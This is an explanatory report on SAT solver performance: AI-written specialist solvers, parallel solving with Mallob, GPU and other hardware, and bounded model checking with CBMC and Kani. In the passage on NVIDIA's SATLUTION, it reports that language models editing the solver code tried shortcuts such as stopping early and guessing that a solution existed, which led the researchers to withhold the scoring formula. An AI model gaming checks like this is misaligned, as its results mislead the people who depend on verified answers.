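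XOR constraints, which require an odd or an even number of variables to be true, create a similar obstacle. They are common in cryptography and error correction. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) explain in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* that CDCL can need exponentially long proofs for them, while Gauss-Jordan elimination, the school method for solving systems of linear equations, handles them in polynomial time. However, elimination works only on linear equations, so it can't replace CDCL. Fichte and colleagues ran Glucose on formulas from a 1992–93 challenge, using hardware and software more than two decades newer. It solved almost all of them in under a second, but five large parity problems were still unsolved after 900 seconds.

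Running times can also vary enormously between similar formulas, or between two runs on the same formula. A lucky early decision may end the search almost at once, but a wrong one may lead the solver into a huge region with no solution. Researchers call such running times heavy-tailed, because extremely long runs are far more common than a bell curve would predict. Suppose a solver that makes some choices at random has a 50% chance of finishing in one second and otherwise takes 10,000 seconds. Its average is about 5,000 seconds. If it restarts with new random choices after each unsuccessful second, the average falls to two seconds.

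This was long the standard explanation for why restarts help, especially on formulas that have solutions, but experience has complicated it. The 2016 version of MapleSAT alternated between phases with few restarts, meant for formulas with solutions, and phases with many, meant for formulas without. Its rule for choosing decisions also made a large difference. After 2,500 seconds it switched to a different rule, and then very quickly solved many of the remaining 2002 formulas. An engineer who stopped those runs after 40 minutes would have concluded that the formulas were too hard.

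Solving time also depends on how a tool translates a problem into a formula. Green and colleagues translated 100 instances of each of three problems, each in up to seven standard ways. General-purpose solvers' times differed substantially between translations of the same problem.

### Solvers tuned and written by AI

Language models have been used to improve solvers since at least 2025. That year's main-track winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, is a version of Kissat modified with their help. Its advantage was on formulas with solutions, which in verification correspond to bugs. It solved 173 of these, ten more than the runner-up. On formulas without solutions, which correspond to proofs that a bug is absent, it solved 154, while the leader in that category, CaDiCaL, solved 161.

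NVIDIA took this approach further with SATLUTION, which Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*. It started with the code of five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each cycle, one language model planned a change and another edited the code. The new version first had to compile and pass 115 simple tests. It then ran on a larger set of formulas with known answers, where a separate program checked every solution and every proof that no solution existed. If the version passed, it ran on all 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, spread over 800 processor nodes, and the results guided the next cycle about an hour later.

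After 70 cycles, the researchers tested the best versions on the 2025 formulas, which they had not used in development. The top three solved 347, 345 and 344. On the same machines, the 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334 and the runner-up 331, both slightly more than in the official results. The best version therefore solved 13 more formulas than the winner, a gain of about 4%, or roughly one year of progress at the average rate in Biere's table. AE-Kissat-MAB was partly the work of language models, although Yu and colleagues present the result as a victory over human-designed solvers.

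The checks were essential. Even with them, 11 versions crashed on some formulas, four gave wrong answers or invalid proofs, and nine were much slower. In an earlier trial without fixed written rules, the models tried shortcuts such as stopping early and guessing that a solution existed. Of the 20 cycles in that trial, seven failed and eight produced much worse solvers. The researchers withheld the competition's scoring formula until after the 33rd cycle to keep the models from optimising for the score alone.

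The 2026 SAT Competition created separate categories for AI-tuned and AI-generated solvers and excluded them from the regular prizes. Green and colleagues report that a prototype built from more than a hundred AI-written solvers won the competition's "SAT track". They probably mean a ranking on formulas that have solutions, since they name satsuma-iter+kissat as the overall winner.

They had a coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a new solver for each of 189 families of formulas, where the formulas in a family share a common origin. The agent could study 80% of the formulas in a family, and had two hours of working time and ten test runs. These specialist solvers cost $37 each on average. Many of them reconstruct the original problem from the clauses and solve it directly. For example, one recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them unsatisfiable by counting rows,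 which avoids the difficulty that makes pigeonhole formulas hard for CDCL. The agent took most of the techniques from published work.

On the formulas that the agent had not seen, the specialists beat the best of four recent competition winners in 121 of the 189 families. Their average score was five times better, including the time needed to check the answers. The score follows the competition's own method, which counts each unsolved formula as twice the time limit, so the improvement can reflect more solved formulas as well as faster solving. When the researchers ran every specialist on the other families, independent checks of the answers exposed one genuine error. A solver sometimes dropped a minus sign when it read an extremely long line, which turned "not x" into "x".

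The gains were less reliable in working verification tools. Green and colleagues built specialist solvers from the formulas that several tools produce, then tested them in those tools on new problems. In one test of whether two versions of a circuit behave identically, the specialist solver was 2.8 times as fast as the tool's own method on 32 new pairs of circuits, or 1.2 times as fast when checking was included. In another, it was 3.5 times as fast, or 2.2 times with checking, but it could handle only eight of 16 pairs.

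For software, the specialized solvers made verification slower. For CBMC, a bounded model checker for C, one specialized solver had outperformed the competition winners on individual formulas. But inside CBMC, it took about 2.6 times as long as the built-in solver on the 13 new proofs that both completed, and about nine times as long with checking. In Kani, the verification tool for Rust, the built-in solver completed all seven new tasks that needed a solver, and the specialized solver completed four. The built-in solvers were faster partly because they don't spend time writing proofs. Kani and CBMC also use incremental solving, which the specialized solvers did not support, so they had to start each query from scratch.

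## Parallel solving and special-purpose hardware

Single-core SAT solvers improve by only a few per cent a year, so anyone who needs answers much sooner has to use more processors or a different kind. Companies and researchers already run solvers on hundreds or thousands of cores at once. The speedup depends mainly on whether they have one hard formula or many separate ones.

### Dividing one formula among processors

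The oldest approach is to split the search. A program can pick three variables and try every combination of their values, which gives eight smaller problems that eight processors can work on separately. The original formula has a solution if any of the eight has one. Cube-and-conquer uses a look-ahead solver, which tests the effect of setting a variable before choosing it, to split the formula into a very large number of cases called cubes. Ordinary CDCL solvers then work through the cubes. There are far more cubes than processors, so a few slow cubes don't leave the other processors idle. Researchers used this method to prove that if every positive integer is red or blue, some Pythagorean triple (such as 3, 4 and 5) has only one colour.

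Splitting depends on choosing the right variables. A variable unrelated to the difficulty produces two problems as hard as the original, and ten such choices would produce 1,024 of them. Other splits produce trivial cases, and processors then spend more time requesting work than solving. Schreiber and Sanders (2024), in *MallobSat*, explain that splitting works best when researchers tune it to one problem. On unfamiliar formulas, it tends to perform worse than a simpler approach.

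A portfolio gives every processor the whole formula, runs a different solver or different settings on each, and takes the first answer. Running times vary so much that this often helps. However, only the run that finishes first contributes to the answer, and the number of usefully different solvers is limited. Schreiber and Sanders cite an analysis of competition data that found little benefit from using more than about 20 solvers.

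Clause sharing lets the other processors contribute. In the earlier clause-learning example, the solver learned "not a or not d" from its first conflict. This clause follows from the formula, so if the solver shares it, the others can safely add it and avoid trying a and d both true. But a thousand solvers learn far more clauses than any one of them can process, so the system has to choose which to share. Most systems favour short clauses because they rule out more assignments. A clause with two literals excludes a quarter of all assignments, while one with ten excludes only one in 1,024.

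### How Mallob shares clauses

Mallob, a system from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has won every cloud track that the SAT Competition has held since 2020. It runs many CDCL solvers, usually about one per core, and twice a second it collects their best new clauses. The processes form a binary tree. Each one merges its own clauses with those from the two processes below it, removes duplicates, keeps the shortest up to a size limit and passes them upwards. The process at the top sends the resulting list back to every process. The size limit grows more slowly than the number of processes, which keeps the traffic manageable on thousands of cores.

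A filter also blocks any clause that the solvers have shared in the last 15 seconds. In one test, it removed 52% of the clauses. The filter helped most on formulas from the model checker CBMC, including some that Amazon's cloud division had submitted as among its hardest. Mallob doesn't need an expensive network. On 640 cores, it solved 325 formulas with a supercomputer's fast connections and 324 with ordinary Gigabit Ethernet.

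Schreiber and Sanders tested how much of the benefit came from sharing and how much from variety among the solvers. They used 768 cores and a limit of 300 seconds per formula:

| Solvers | Solved with sharing | Solved without sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Different settings | 324 | 223 |
| Identical copies | 323 | 120 |

Identical copies of a solver work almost as well as copies with different settings because shared clauses reach them at slightly different moments, so their searches soon diverge. Sharing helps most with formulas that have no solution. When the copies had different settings, sharing raised the number solved from 70 to 166 for these formulas, but only from 153 to 158 for formulas with solutions.

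Some of the remaining waste came from each solver simplifying the formula for itself, so hundreds of cores repeated the same work. If simplification takes 3 seconds of a 100-second run and more cores can't shorten it, the run will always take at least 3 seconds, so adding cores can't make it more than about 33 times faster. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and Biere (2025), in *Streamlining Distributed SAT Solver Design*, measured this effect on 768 cores, where search took up 79% of the solvers' time, compared with 86% for a single solver.

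Simplification also limited clause sharing, because a solver that has eliminated a variable can't use clauses that contain it. When the researchers turned simplification off, a single solver performed much worse, but the 768-core system became 3.7% faster on average and solved 12 more formulas. The exception was formulas for checking whether two circuits are equivalent, on which simplification still helped a great deal. Mallob now simplifies the formula on separate cores while the others start searching, then gradually moves them to the simplified version.

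### Speedups on up to 3,072 cores

Schreiber and Sanders compared Mallob's speed with that of Kissat-MAB-HyWalk, the best single-core solver of 2022, on the 400 formulas of the 2021 competition. Kissat-MAB-HyWalk had up to 32 hours per formula. The speedups below cover only formulas that both systems solved. The total speedup is the ratio of the two systems' total running times on these formulas, so long runs affect it most.

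| Cores | Formulas solved in 300 seconds | Median speedup | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 257 | 6.5 | 12 |
| 96 | 305 | 11 | 22 |
| 384 | 321 | 19 | 63 |
| 1,536 | 331 | 33 | 139 |
| 3,072 | 337 | 41 | 159 |

With 1,536 cores, Mallob solved as many formulas in five minutes each as the single-core solver did in 32 hours each. But the median speedup on 3,072 cores was only 41, so a typical formula used about 75 times as much processor time as it would have on one core. From 24 cores upwards, each doubling of the cores raised the median speedup by only about 30%. At that rate, halving the solving time for a typical formula takes about six times as many cores.

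These figures are still much better than those of HordeSat, Mallob's predecessor. In its original tests, HordeSat reached a median speedup of 13.8 on 1,024 cores and 13.1 on 2,048, so doubling the cores brought no gain. An updated version reached 17.5 on 1,536 cores, about half of Mallob's figure.

Harder formulas benefit more from parallel solving. On the 40 that took the single-core solver over an hour, 3,072 cores gave an average speedup of 419. The 14 formulas that took longer to solve in parallel had all taken less than 1.4 seconds on one core, so the overhead of running in parallel outweighed any gain. Difficulty is only one factor. With 3,072 cores, a variant of the pigeonhole problem was solved 638 times as fast, but some formulas from checking string operations in programs were solved only 13 to 25 times as fast, even though they had taken 13 to 30 minutes on one core.

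The structure of the proof may be one reason for such differences. If a proof contains a long chain in which each clause depends on the one before, extra processors can't derive the later clauses until they have the earlier ones. Researchers have found such bottlenecks in typical proofs from single-core solvers. But a parallel solver can find a different proof, and one of similar length may have fewer bottlenecks, so it is unclear how much this limits solvers in practice.

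Large machines can also solve formulas that earlier attempts could not. Schreiber and Sanders chose 100 formulas that apparently no solver had ever solved, and gave Mallob 3,072 cores and 20 minutes for each. It solved 22. One of these came from verifying a processor design that can start as many as 16 instructions out of order. Mallob solved it in 14 minutes, after it had gone unsolved in the 2010, 2016 and 2022 competitions.

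### One, 32 and 800 cores in the 2026 competition

The 2026 SAT Competition had separate tracks for one core, for one large machine and for a group of machines in the cloud. SAtRes, the group that develops Mallob, gives the winners' results. Multiplying the cores by the time limit gives the most computing each winner could spend on one formula:

| Track | Winner | Cores | Time limit (seconds) | Core-seconds per formula | Formulas solved |
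|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | satsuma-iter+kissat | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 276 |
| Parallel | mallob-quick | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 300 |
| Cloud | mallob-quick | 800 | 200 | 160,000 | 301 |

Going from one core to 32 multiplied the computing budget by 6.4 and solved 24 more formulas, an increase of 9%. Going from 32 cores to 800 multiplied the budget by another five but solved only one more. The extra computing mostly reduced the waiting time. The longest wait fell from 83 minutes to 17, and then to a little over three. Judged by the time limits, 25 times as many cores did about the same job in a fifth of the time.

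This can still be a good bargain for a company. At a hypothetical price of five cents per core-hour, the three budgets come to about 7 cents, 44 cents and $2.22 per formula. Spending two dollars on a formula is worthwhile if it saves an engineer more than an hour, but not if the formula is one of a million that nobody is waiting for.

The comparison is rough because the tracks differ in more than the number of cores. Single-core solvers had to produce a proof whenever they reported that a formula had no solution, which takes time, and parallel solvers did not. According to the SAT Competition's rules, the tracks also used different processors, and the main track allowed 32 gigabytes of memory, while the parallel track's machines had 256. SAtRes compares the counts directly, which makes sense only if both tracks used the same formulas. They did in 2020, according to *SAT Competition 2020*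 (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021).

The choice of solver also made a large difference. The runner-up in the parallel track solved 282 formulas, only six more than the single-core winner. Both winning programs used Kissat and the symmetry-breaking tool Satsuma. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mallob ran Satsuma alongside the search and switched to Satsuma's simplified formula when it was ready. The year before, without Satsuma, Mallob won the parallel track by only 3% on the competition's score, according to SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025).

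Fewer solvers compete at the largest scale. Mallob was the only qualified entrant in the SAT Competition's cloud track in 2026 and one of two in 2022. The competition dropped the track for 2025 because it was too demanding to organise.

### One hard query or many independent ones

A company with many separate formulas doesn't need any of these methods, because it can run each formula on its own core. Suppose it has 1,000 formulas that each take one core an hour. With 1,000 cores, it can finish them all in an hour. If it instead uses all 1,000 cores on one formula at a time, with a speedup of 30, it gets the first answer in two minutes but takes 33 hours to finish the set.

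Mallob can start many formulas at once and reassign cores as the easy ones finish. Schreiber and Sanders gave it the 400 formulas from 2021 and two hours in total. Separate copies of Kissat on 400 cores would have solved 303. Mallob solved 319 with 400 cores, 334 with 1,600 and 347 with 6,400. When each formula kept a fixed share of the 6,400 cores, Mallob solved only 332, slightly fewer than it solved with 1,600 cores and reassignment. *Distributed Incremental SAT Solving with Mallob* (Schreiber, 2025) reports running 587 planning problems at once on 2,348 cores, four for each problem, with significant speedups where SAT solving had taken up much of the time.

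For some small queries, a tool needs the answer to one before it can issue the next. In *Massively Parallel Bit-Precise Verification with Bitwuzla and Mallob*, Schreiber, Niemetz and Preiner (2026) found that a single SMT problem can lead to thousands of SAT queries, many so easy that a delay of 5 to 10 milliseconds in distributing each one matters.

The evidence is indirect, but it suggests that verifying AI-generated code mostly involves many independent queries. The 2024 study that used the model checker ESBMC covered about 310,000 separate programs, averaging only 86 lines each. COBALT, the tool in Blain and Noiseux's study, sends an SMT solver a separate query for each suspicious piece of code. Even one program can produce work that machines can share. Schreiber and Sanders note in *Scalable SAT Solving on Demand* that a single verification task can produce many formulas, and they recommend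 processing them together.

Both studies looked at short, self-contained code. A change to a large system may raise a question that involves many components at once, and the Amazon formulas show that checking real code can produce very hard queries. A company can therefore expect to keep up with a growing number of small programs by renting more machines, at a proportional cost. If AI systems write larger and more interconnected programs, more of the work will be formulas on which doubling the cores saves less than a quarter of the time.

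### Why AI chips suit SAT badly

The AI industry has bought an enormous number of GPUs, processors that run thousands of small calculations at once. Verification would benefit from that investment if SAT solvers could use GPUs well, but the kind of work GPUs do fast is almost the opposite of SAT solving.

Neural networks mostly multiply matrices. Multiplying two matrices, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, involves two million numbers and a billion multiplications, so the chip uses each number 1,000 times. The numbers lie next to each other in memory, and neighbouring threads carry out the same instruction on neighbouring data. The chip can therefore fetch data in large blocks and keep its arithmetic units busy.

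A CDCL solver spends most of its time on propagation. When a variable becomes false, the solver looks up the clauses that watch it, which may lie anywhere in memory. It reads a few literals from each and makes a comparison or two, and the result determines what it reads next. On a GPU, neighbouring threads would need data from distant parts of memory and would often take different branches of the program, so many would have to wait. *GPU-based parallelism for ASP-solving* (2019), which concerns a closely related kind of logic problem, describes the same combination of scattered data, unpredictable access and little arithmetic.

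Propagation is also partly sequential. In the earlier example, setting c to true forced d, which forced e, which caused the conflict, so adding threads would not have let the solver find e before d.

*GpuShareSat* (2020) leaves the search on the CPU and uses the GPU to help with clause sharing. According to the paper, running a separate solver on each GPU thread is impractical because each thread has much less memory and cache than a CPU core, and a standard solver needs a lot of both on large formulas. Using many threads for one solver would require them to communicate constantly.

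### What GPUs have accelerated

ParaFROST simplifies the formula on the GPU, then passes it to a CDCL solver on the CPU. The simplification includes eliminating variables and removing clauses that shorter ones make redundant. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and Biere report that the GPU sped up some tasks, such as clearing unused clauses from memory, by a factor of more than ten, but variable elimination by a factor of only about 1.5.

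Neither figure is a speedup for the whole solver. In measurements of Kissat on one core, everything other than search took 14% of the time. If a GPU reduced that to zero, Kissat would run about 16% faster (1/0.86). The gain could be larger if the GPU made more thorough simplification practical, but *GaloisSAT* (2026) notes that on hard formulas where simplification helps little, the work falls back on the CPU.

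*TurboSAT* (2025) adapts the method to the hardware. It expresses the formula as a matrix multiplication and scores how far an assignment is from satisfying all the clauses. It improves the score using gradients, as in neural network training, and passes promising partial assignments to a multithreaded CPU solver. On competition formulas with solutions, its best speedups over a CPU solver were more than 200-fold. But *GaloisSAT* reports the overall gain over CaDiCaL as about twofold under the competition's scoring method.

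The gradient search can't show that a formula has no solution, because it may miss one that exists. In verification, it could therefore help find bugs, but the CPU would still have to prove that there are none.

GPUs may be more useful for the counting and parity constraints that CDCL handles badly. *Accelerated Fourier SAT (AFSAT)* (2026) presents a GPU solver for both kinds of constraint. On random counting problems and parity problems with errors, AFSAT was at least as fast as FastFourierSAT, and usually faster. But FastFourierSAT also runs on a GPU, so an engineer can't use this comparison to decide whether to replace a CPU solver.

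### Reprogrammable, custom and in-memory chips

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Researchers have been building SAT hardware on FPGAs for more than two decades because a dedicated circuit can check many clauses at once, without fetching and decoding an instruction for each step. *Accelerating Boolean Constraint Propagation for Efficient SAT-Solving on FPGAs* (2024) is a recent example.

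The rest of the solver limits the benefit. If propagation takes 80% of the running time and the chip makes it ten times as fast, the whole solver becomes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if propagation took no time, the solver would be only five times as fast. A custom chip built only for propagation could run faster than an FPGA, but the same limit would apply. Large formulas and their learned clauses also may not fit on the chip, and fetching them from external memory brings back the delays that the special circuit was meant to avoid.

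In-memory computing avoids moving data by doing the calculation where the clauses are stored. In some designs, an array of memory cells stores the clauses, electrical signals represent the variables' values, and the array's output shows which clauses are still false. The device then changes some values and checks the clauses again.

*Accelerating Hybrid XOR-CNF Boolean Satisfiability Problems Natively with In-Memory Computing* (2025) compares several such accelerators. In simulations, its complete design was about five times as fast as an earlier proof-of-concept system and used about a tenth of the energy. Compared with other groups' accelerators, it ranged from about 15 times faster to 2.4 times slower. The researchers expect that handling XOR constraints directly, rather than translating them into many ordinary clauses, will bring another tenfold improvement on suitable problems.

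The formulas in this comparison were random, with three literals per clause and only 20 or 50 variables. An ordinary solver on a laptop solves these in a fraction of a second, while verification tools produce formulas with millions of variables. The measurements may matter for devices that must solve small problems quickly on little power, but they are not evidence of the same gains in verifying a processor design.

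### Quantum proposals

A quantum computer could search for a solution with Grover's algorithm, which takes roughly the square root of the number of steps needed to try every assignment. For 300 variables, this reduces 2^300 steps to about 2^150, which would still take more than 10^28 years at a billion steps a second. CDCL solvers routinely handle much larger formulas because they learn from conflicts and use the formula's structure, which Grover's algorithm ignores. Quantum backtracking algorithms use some of that structure by speeding up a search that abandons failing branches.

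*Assessing fault-tolerant quantum advantage for k-SAT with structure* (2024) estimates how quantum algorithms for solving logical formulas would perform on a future quantum computer that corrects its own errors. The researchers ran a conventional backtracking solver on random formulas with adjustable structure and used its behaviour to calculate the quantum running times. Earlier work had suggested that quantum computers could beat conventional solvers within a day on completely random formulas. In the new estimates, quantum computers did so only on formulas with no structure, and only if they could run a very large number of operations in parallel. Circuits and programs produce highly structured formulas, so verification is one of the less promising uses for these algorithms.

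## Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking looks for a violation within a fixed number of steps, the bound k, by turning those steps into one formula for a SAT solver. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues introduced the method in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (1999). Model checkers of the time often stored the set of all reachable states in graphs called binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which could outgrow a computer's memory. Bounded model checking never builds that set. However, it usually can't show that runs longer than k steps are safe, so engineers have used it mainly to find bugs.

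### A formula for two steps

The formula joins three parts with "and": a description of the initial state, k copies of the transition relation (the rule for which state can follow which), and the condition that at least one state violates the requirement.

Consider a two-bit counter that starts at 0 and adds 1 in every step in which its input e is true. Bit a is worth 2 and bit b is worth 1. The requirement is that the counter never reaches 3, where both bits are true. Every step needs its own copy of the variables, so a1 is the value of a after one step. For k = 2, the formula is:

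```
initial state:  not a0  and  not b0
step 1:         b1 = (b0 xor e0)  and  a1 = (a0 xor (b0 and e0))
step 2:         b2 = (b1 xor e1)  and  a2 = (a1 xor (b1 and e1))
violation:      (a0 and b0)  or  (a1 and b1)  or  (a2 and b2)
```

"Xor" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so b flips whenever e is true, and a flips when there is a 1 to carry.

The solver may choose e0 and e1 freely, so the formula covers all four input sequences. The counter doesn't get past 2 in any of them, so the formula has no solution. For k = 3, the tool adds a third step and the alternative "a3 and b3". Setting all three inputs to true now satisfies the formula, and the solution gives the failing run 00, 01, 10, 11.

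Tools usually start with a small bound and raise it, so the first counterexample they find is as short as possible. Each formula contains most of the previous one, which lets an incremental solver keep the clauses it has learned. The parallel system Mallob also supports incremental solving, according to SAtRes' *FLoC'26* (2026).

A finite run alone cannot violate a requirement that something must eventually happen. For such requirements, the formula also requires the last state to lead back to an earlier one, so that the run can repeat forever. The 1999 paper's example is a three-bit shift register that should be empty after three shifts but wrongly takes in a 1 each time. The counterexample is a register that stays full of ones.

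For programs, a tool such as CBMC copies out the loop body. With a bound of 2, the loop `while (x > 0) { x = f(x); }` becomes:

```
if (x > 0) {
    x = f(x);
    if (x > 0) {
        x = f(x);
        assert(!(x > 0));
    }
}
```

The tool then creates a new variable for each assignment to x, just as the counter has a new a and b for each step. The last line is an unwinding assertion, which fails if some run needs a third pass through the loop.

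### Size and solving time

The formula grows roughly in proportion to the bound. For example, a circuit with 10,000 two-input AND gates needs about 30,000 clauses per step, so 50 steps need 1.5 million clauses and 100 steps need three million. The translation in the 1999 paper could grow with the square of the bound for complicated requirements about time, but *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) describes one that grows linearly.

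Solving time can grow much faster, because each step adds variables and the worst-case time is exponential in their number. The 1999 paper reports results for the same circuit and requirement at different bounds. The circuit has 15 cells that take turns using a shared resource. Doubling the bound from 5 to 10 doubled the memory used by the solver SATO from 11 to 22 megabytes, but raised its time from 1 second to 168. The time for another solver, PROVE, rose from 27 seconds to 1,992.

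These solvers are more than 25 years old, and the increase depends on the problem as well as the bound. The computer company Compaq used bounded model checking on the memory system of its Alpha processor, with these solving times:

| Bound | Seconds |
|---|---|
| 25 | 85 |
| 26 | 19 |
| 34 | 586 |
| 38 | 39 |
| 53 | 1,995 |
| 56 | 2,337 |
| 76 | 619 |
| 144 | 10,820 |

Checking time generally rises with the number of steps, but the check at 76 steps took about a quarter as long as the one at 56. Biere and colleagues, whose survey reports these results, put the usual limit for hardware at about 80 steps.

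Modern solvers still run into such limits. In *FRAIG-BMC*, Yu, Che and Zhang (2025) compared 17 circuits with rearranged versions of themselves and recorded how many steps each tool could check in an hour. The established tool ABC reached 1,300 steps on a circuit for DES encryption but only five on circuits for AES encryption and the SHA-256 hash function. Its median across the 17 circuits was 13. FRAIG-BMC merges parts of the unrolled circuit that always have the same value, which raised the median to 41 but reduced the number of steps on three circuits.

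Software shows the same pattern. *Unbounded Software Model Checking with Incremental SAT-Solving* (2018) reports tests of the checker LLBMC with bounds of 10, 100 and 1,000. LLBMC was fast at 10 but solved fewer problems than at 100, and at 1,000 it ran out of time on the more complex programs.

### What "no bug up to k" guarantees

If the formula has no solution, no run of up to k steps violates the requirement, whatever the inputs. A violation could still occur at step k + 1, as with the two-bit counter, which passes at k = 2 and fails at k = 3.

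Every finite system has a bound large enough to cover everything. To prove that a bad state never occurs, it is enough to check as many steps as it takes to reach the most distant reachable state. For the two-bit counter that is three steps, but for a 32-bit version it is 4,294,967,295.

This distance is hard to find because the tool has to show that for every long run there exists a shorter one to the same state. Ordinary SAT solvers don't handle statements that nest "there exists" inside "for every". They can check whether the system has a run of a given length that never repeats a state. Once no such run exists, the bound is large enough, but it is often far larger than the distance. For example, if every state can lead directly to every other, one step reaches them all, but a run can visit every state before repeating one.

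For programs, the unwinding assertions show whether the bound is sufficient. If they all hold, no run goes through a loop more times than the tool has unrolled it, and the result covers every run in the model. If one fails, the result is inconclusive for longer runs. According to *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), the verifier CPAchecker follows the same rule, answering "true" only if it has unrolled every loop completely, and "unknown" if it has not but has found no bug.

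Delmas and colleagues give an example of a sufficient bound that is of little use. Firecracker, Amazon's software for running virtual machines, contains Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. With 64-bit inputs, its loop runs at most 93 times, so a bound of 94 is enough. But with that bound, their tool Kani had not finished after an hour.

Engineers can make the problem smaller by limiting the runs they consider. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020) describes checks of a vehicle control system in which engineers considered only failures within a limited period after start-up. They set the bound at 70 steps on that basis, and each check then typically took 3 to 10 minutes. With software, an engineer might assume that a message has at most eight bytes, so that a loop over its bytes ends after eight passes. The unwinding assertion would then hold, but the proof would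 not cover longer messages.

### k-induction

k-induction can prove a requirement for runs of any length. It needs two queries. The base case is ordinary bounded model checking, which shows that the first k states are all good. The induction step ignores the initial state and checks whether any k consecutive good states can lead to a bad one. If neither query has a solution, a bad state can never occur, because the first one would have to follow k good ones.

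Suppose a three-bit counter counts from 0 to 4 and then returns to 0, and the requirement is that it never reaches 7. The values 5, 6 and 7 never occur, but the circuit would go from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7. With k = 1, the induction step fails because 6 leads to 7. With k = 2, it fails because of the sequence 5, 6, 7. Both failures are false alarms. With k = 3, it succeeds because no state leads to 5, so three consecutive values other than 7 can't come before 7.

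If the counter can also pause, the sequence 5, 5, 6, 7 makes the proof fail at k = 3, and longer pauses make it fail at every larger k. Requiring all states in the sequence to be different fixes this, and it is safe because the shortest path to a bad state never repeats a state. But the tool then has to compare every pair of states, and the number of pairs grows with the square of k.

Even so, k may have to be impractically large. If the counter has 32 bits and must never reach its highest value, more than four billion unreachable values come before it, and k-induction needs a k of that size. *Space-Efficient Bounded Model Checking* (2007) notes that the required depth can be exponential in the size of the system.

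A stronger requirement is sometimes much easier to prove. "The counter never exceeds 4" can be proved with k = 1, however many bits the counter has, because every value up to 4 leads to another value up to 4. Such a statement is called an inductive invariant. It plays the same role for a whole system as a loop invariant does for a loop, and the difficult part is finding one.

### IC3

IC3, also known as property-directed reachability (PDR), searches for an inductive invariant automatically. Aaron Bradley introduced it in 2011. It solves many small formulas that each cover a single step, rather than one formula that covers many steps.

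For the three-bit counter, the solver first finds that 6 leads to 7. IC3 then looks for states that lead to 6 and finds 5. No other state leads to 5, so IC3 adds a clause that excludes it. The only remaining state that leads to 6 is 6 itself, when the counter pauses, so IC3 can exclude 6 too. The counter starts outside the excluded states and no allowed step enters them, which proves the requirement.

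In a larger system, IC3 can't immediately prove that a state is unreachable, so it keeps one set of clauses for the states reachable within one step, another for two steps, and so on. When two successive sets become equivalent, no step leads out of the states they describe, so the clauses form an inductive invariant.

IC3 also shortens each clause where possible so that the clause excludes many states at once, which is why IC3 can succeed where k-induction needs an enormous depth. For a 32-bit counter, 31 short clauses are enough to state that the value never exceeds 4: one for each of the upper 29 bits and two for the lower three.

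IC3 gets stuck when the invariant has no compact description in clauses. Suppose a system always keeps an even number of its 32 bits true. A person can state this invariant in a few words, but expressing it directly in clauses over those bits takes 2^31 clauses, about two billion. IC3 may also keep excluding unreachable states one small group at a time without finding the pattern they share.

### Invariants supplied by the programmer

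In Kani, programmers can supply the invariant themselves. The tool checks that it holds when the loop starts. It then assigns arbitrary values that satisfy the invariant to the variables that the loop changes, and checks that one more pass preserves it. The formula contains only two copies of the loop body, however many times the loop runs.

In Hifitime, a time-management library used in aerospace, Kani took 91.8 seconds to verify one loop by unrolling its 19 iterations and 0.2 seconds using an invariant. An invariant also cut the verification time for the greatest-common-divisor function from more than an hour to 0.54 seconds, but that comparison is less fair because the faster check proved only that the result is positive, while the original check was that it divides both inputs. The invariant implies the stronger property, but the SMT solver could not derive that property automatically.

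*Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) examines 24 open-source projects that use CBMC or Kani and finds loop invariants in only three.

### CBMC, ESBMC and Kani in practice

CBMC and ESBMC check C code, and Kani translates Rust into a form that CBMC can check. In a preliminary search of GitHub, Kolyakov and colleagues found 96 repositories that used Kani, 38 that used CBMC and 10 that used ESBMC.

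Engineers rarely apply bounded model checkers to a whole program. For each function they want to check, they write a harness, a kind of unit test whose inputs can take any value allowed by the stated assumptions. If the function calls others that are too complex to include, they can replace those with simplified models. The tools also automatically check for faults such as overflows and invalid memory accesses.

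Kolyakov and colleagues collected and ran 2,005 harnesses. The median harness had seven lines of code and took 0.62 seconds. Within limits of 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory, 1,896 finished, and another 52 finished under higher limits. Among harnesses where engineers had set loop bounds, the median largest bound was only two, although one harness had a bound of 1,515.

These times are probably shorter than they would be for arbitrary code, because developers tend to keep the proofs that run quickly. One project had disabled 12 proofs in its regular checks because they were too slow.

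The study also shows that running time is hard to predict from code size. In the fitted model for CBMC, time grows as the number of lines covered to the power 1.22, so twice as much code takes about 2.3 times as long. For Kani, the factor is about 2.1. But the number of lines explained only 27% of the variation, and harnesses that covered similar amounts of code differed in running time by a factor of up to 10,000.

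Most harnesses covered nearly all the code they could reach, but together they covered little of the larger projects. The projects had between 35 and 12,570 functions, and the harnesses reached at most 264 in any one project. Coverage of the large projects was therefore limited more by the number of proofs people had written than by the time each proof took to run.

For *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025), researchers wrote 73 harnesses for four embedded operating systems. Each harness took an average of 87 minutes to write and 61 seconds to run. At that rate, writing one for each of 12,570 functions would take about 18,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work. The harnesses detected 74% of the known defects that the researchers had put back into the code, and larger bounds exposed another 9%.

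Once harnesses exist, companies can run them on every code change. Firecracker's 34 harnesses take 21 minutes to run. An effort to verify the Rust standard library runs 16,748 automatically generated harnesses in 69 minutes, using parallel machines and saved results. *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort* (2025) reports that six of the first nine challenges completed in that project used Kani.

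The proofs can find bugs that other methods miss. In s2n-quic, Amazon's implementation of a network protocol, one function calculates how much data fits in a packet. A fuzzer ran it 16,777,216 times in just over ten minutes without a failure, but Kani found a failing input in 20 seconds. The bug occurred only near the size where a length field grows from one byte to two, which few random inputs reach.

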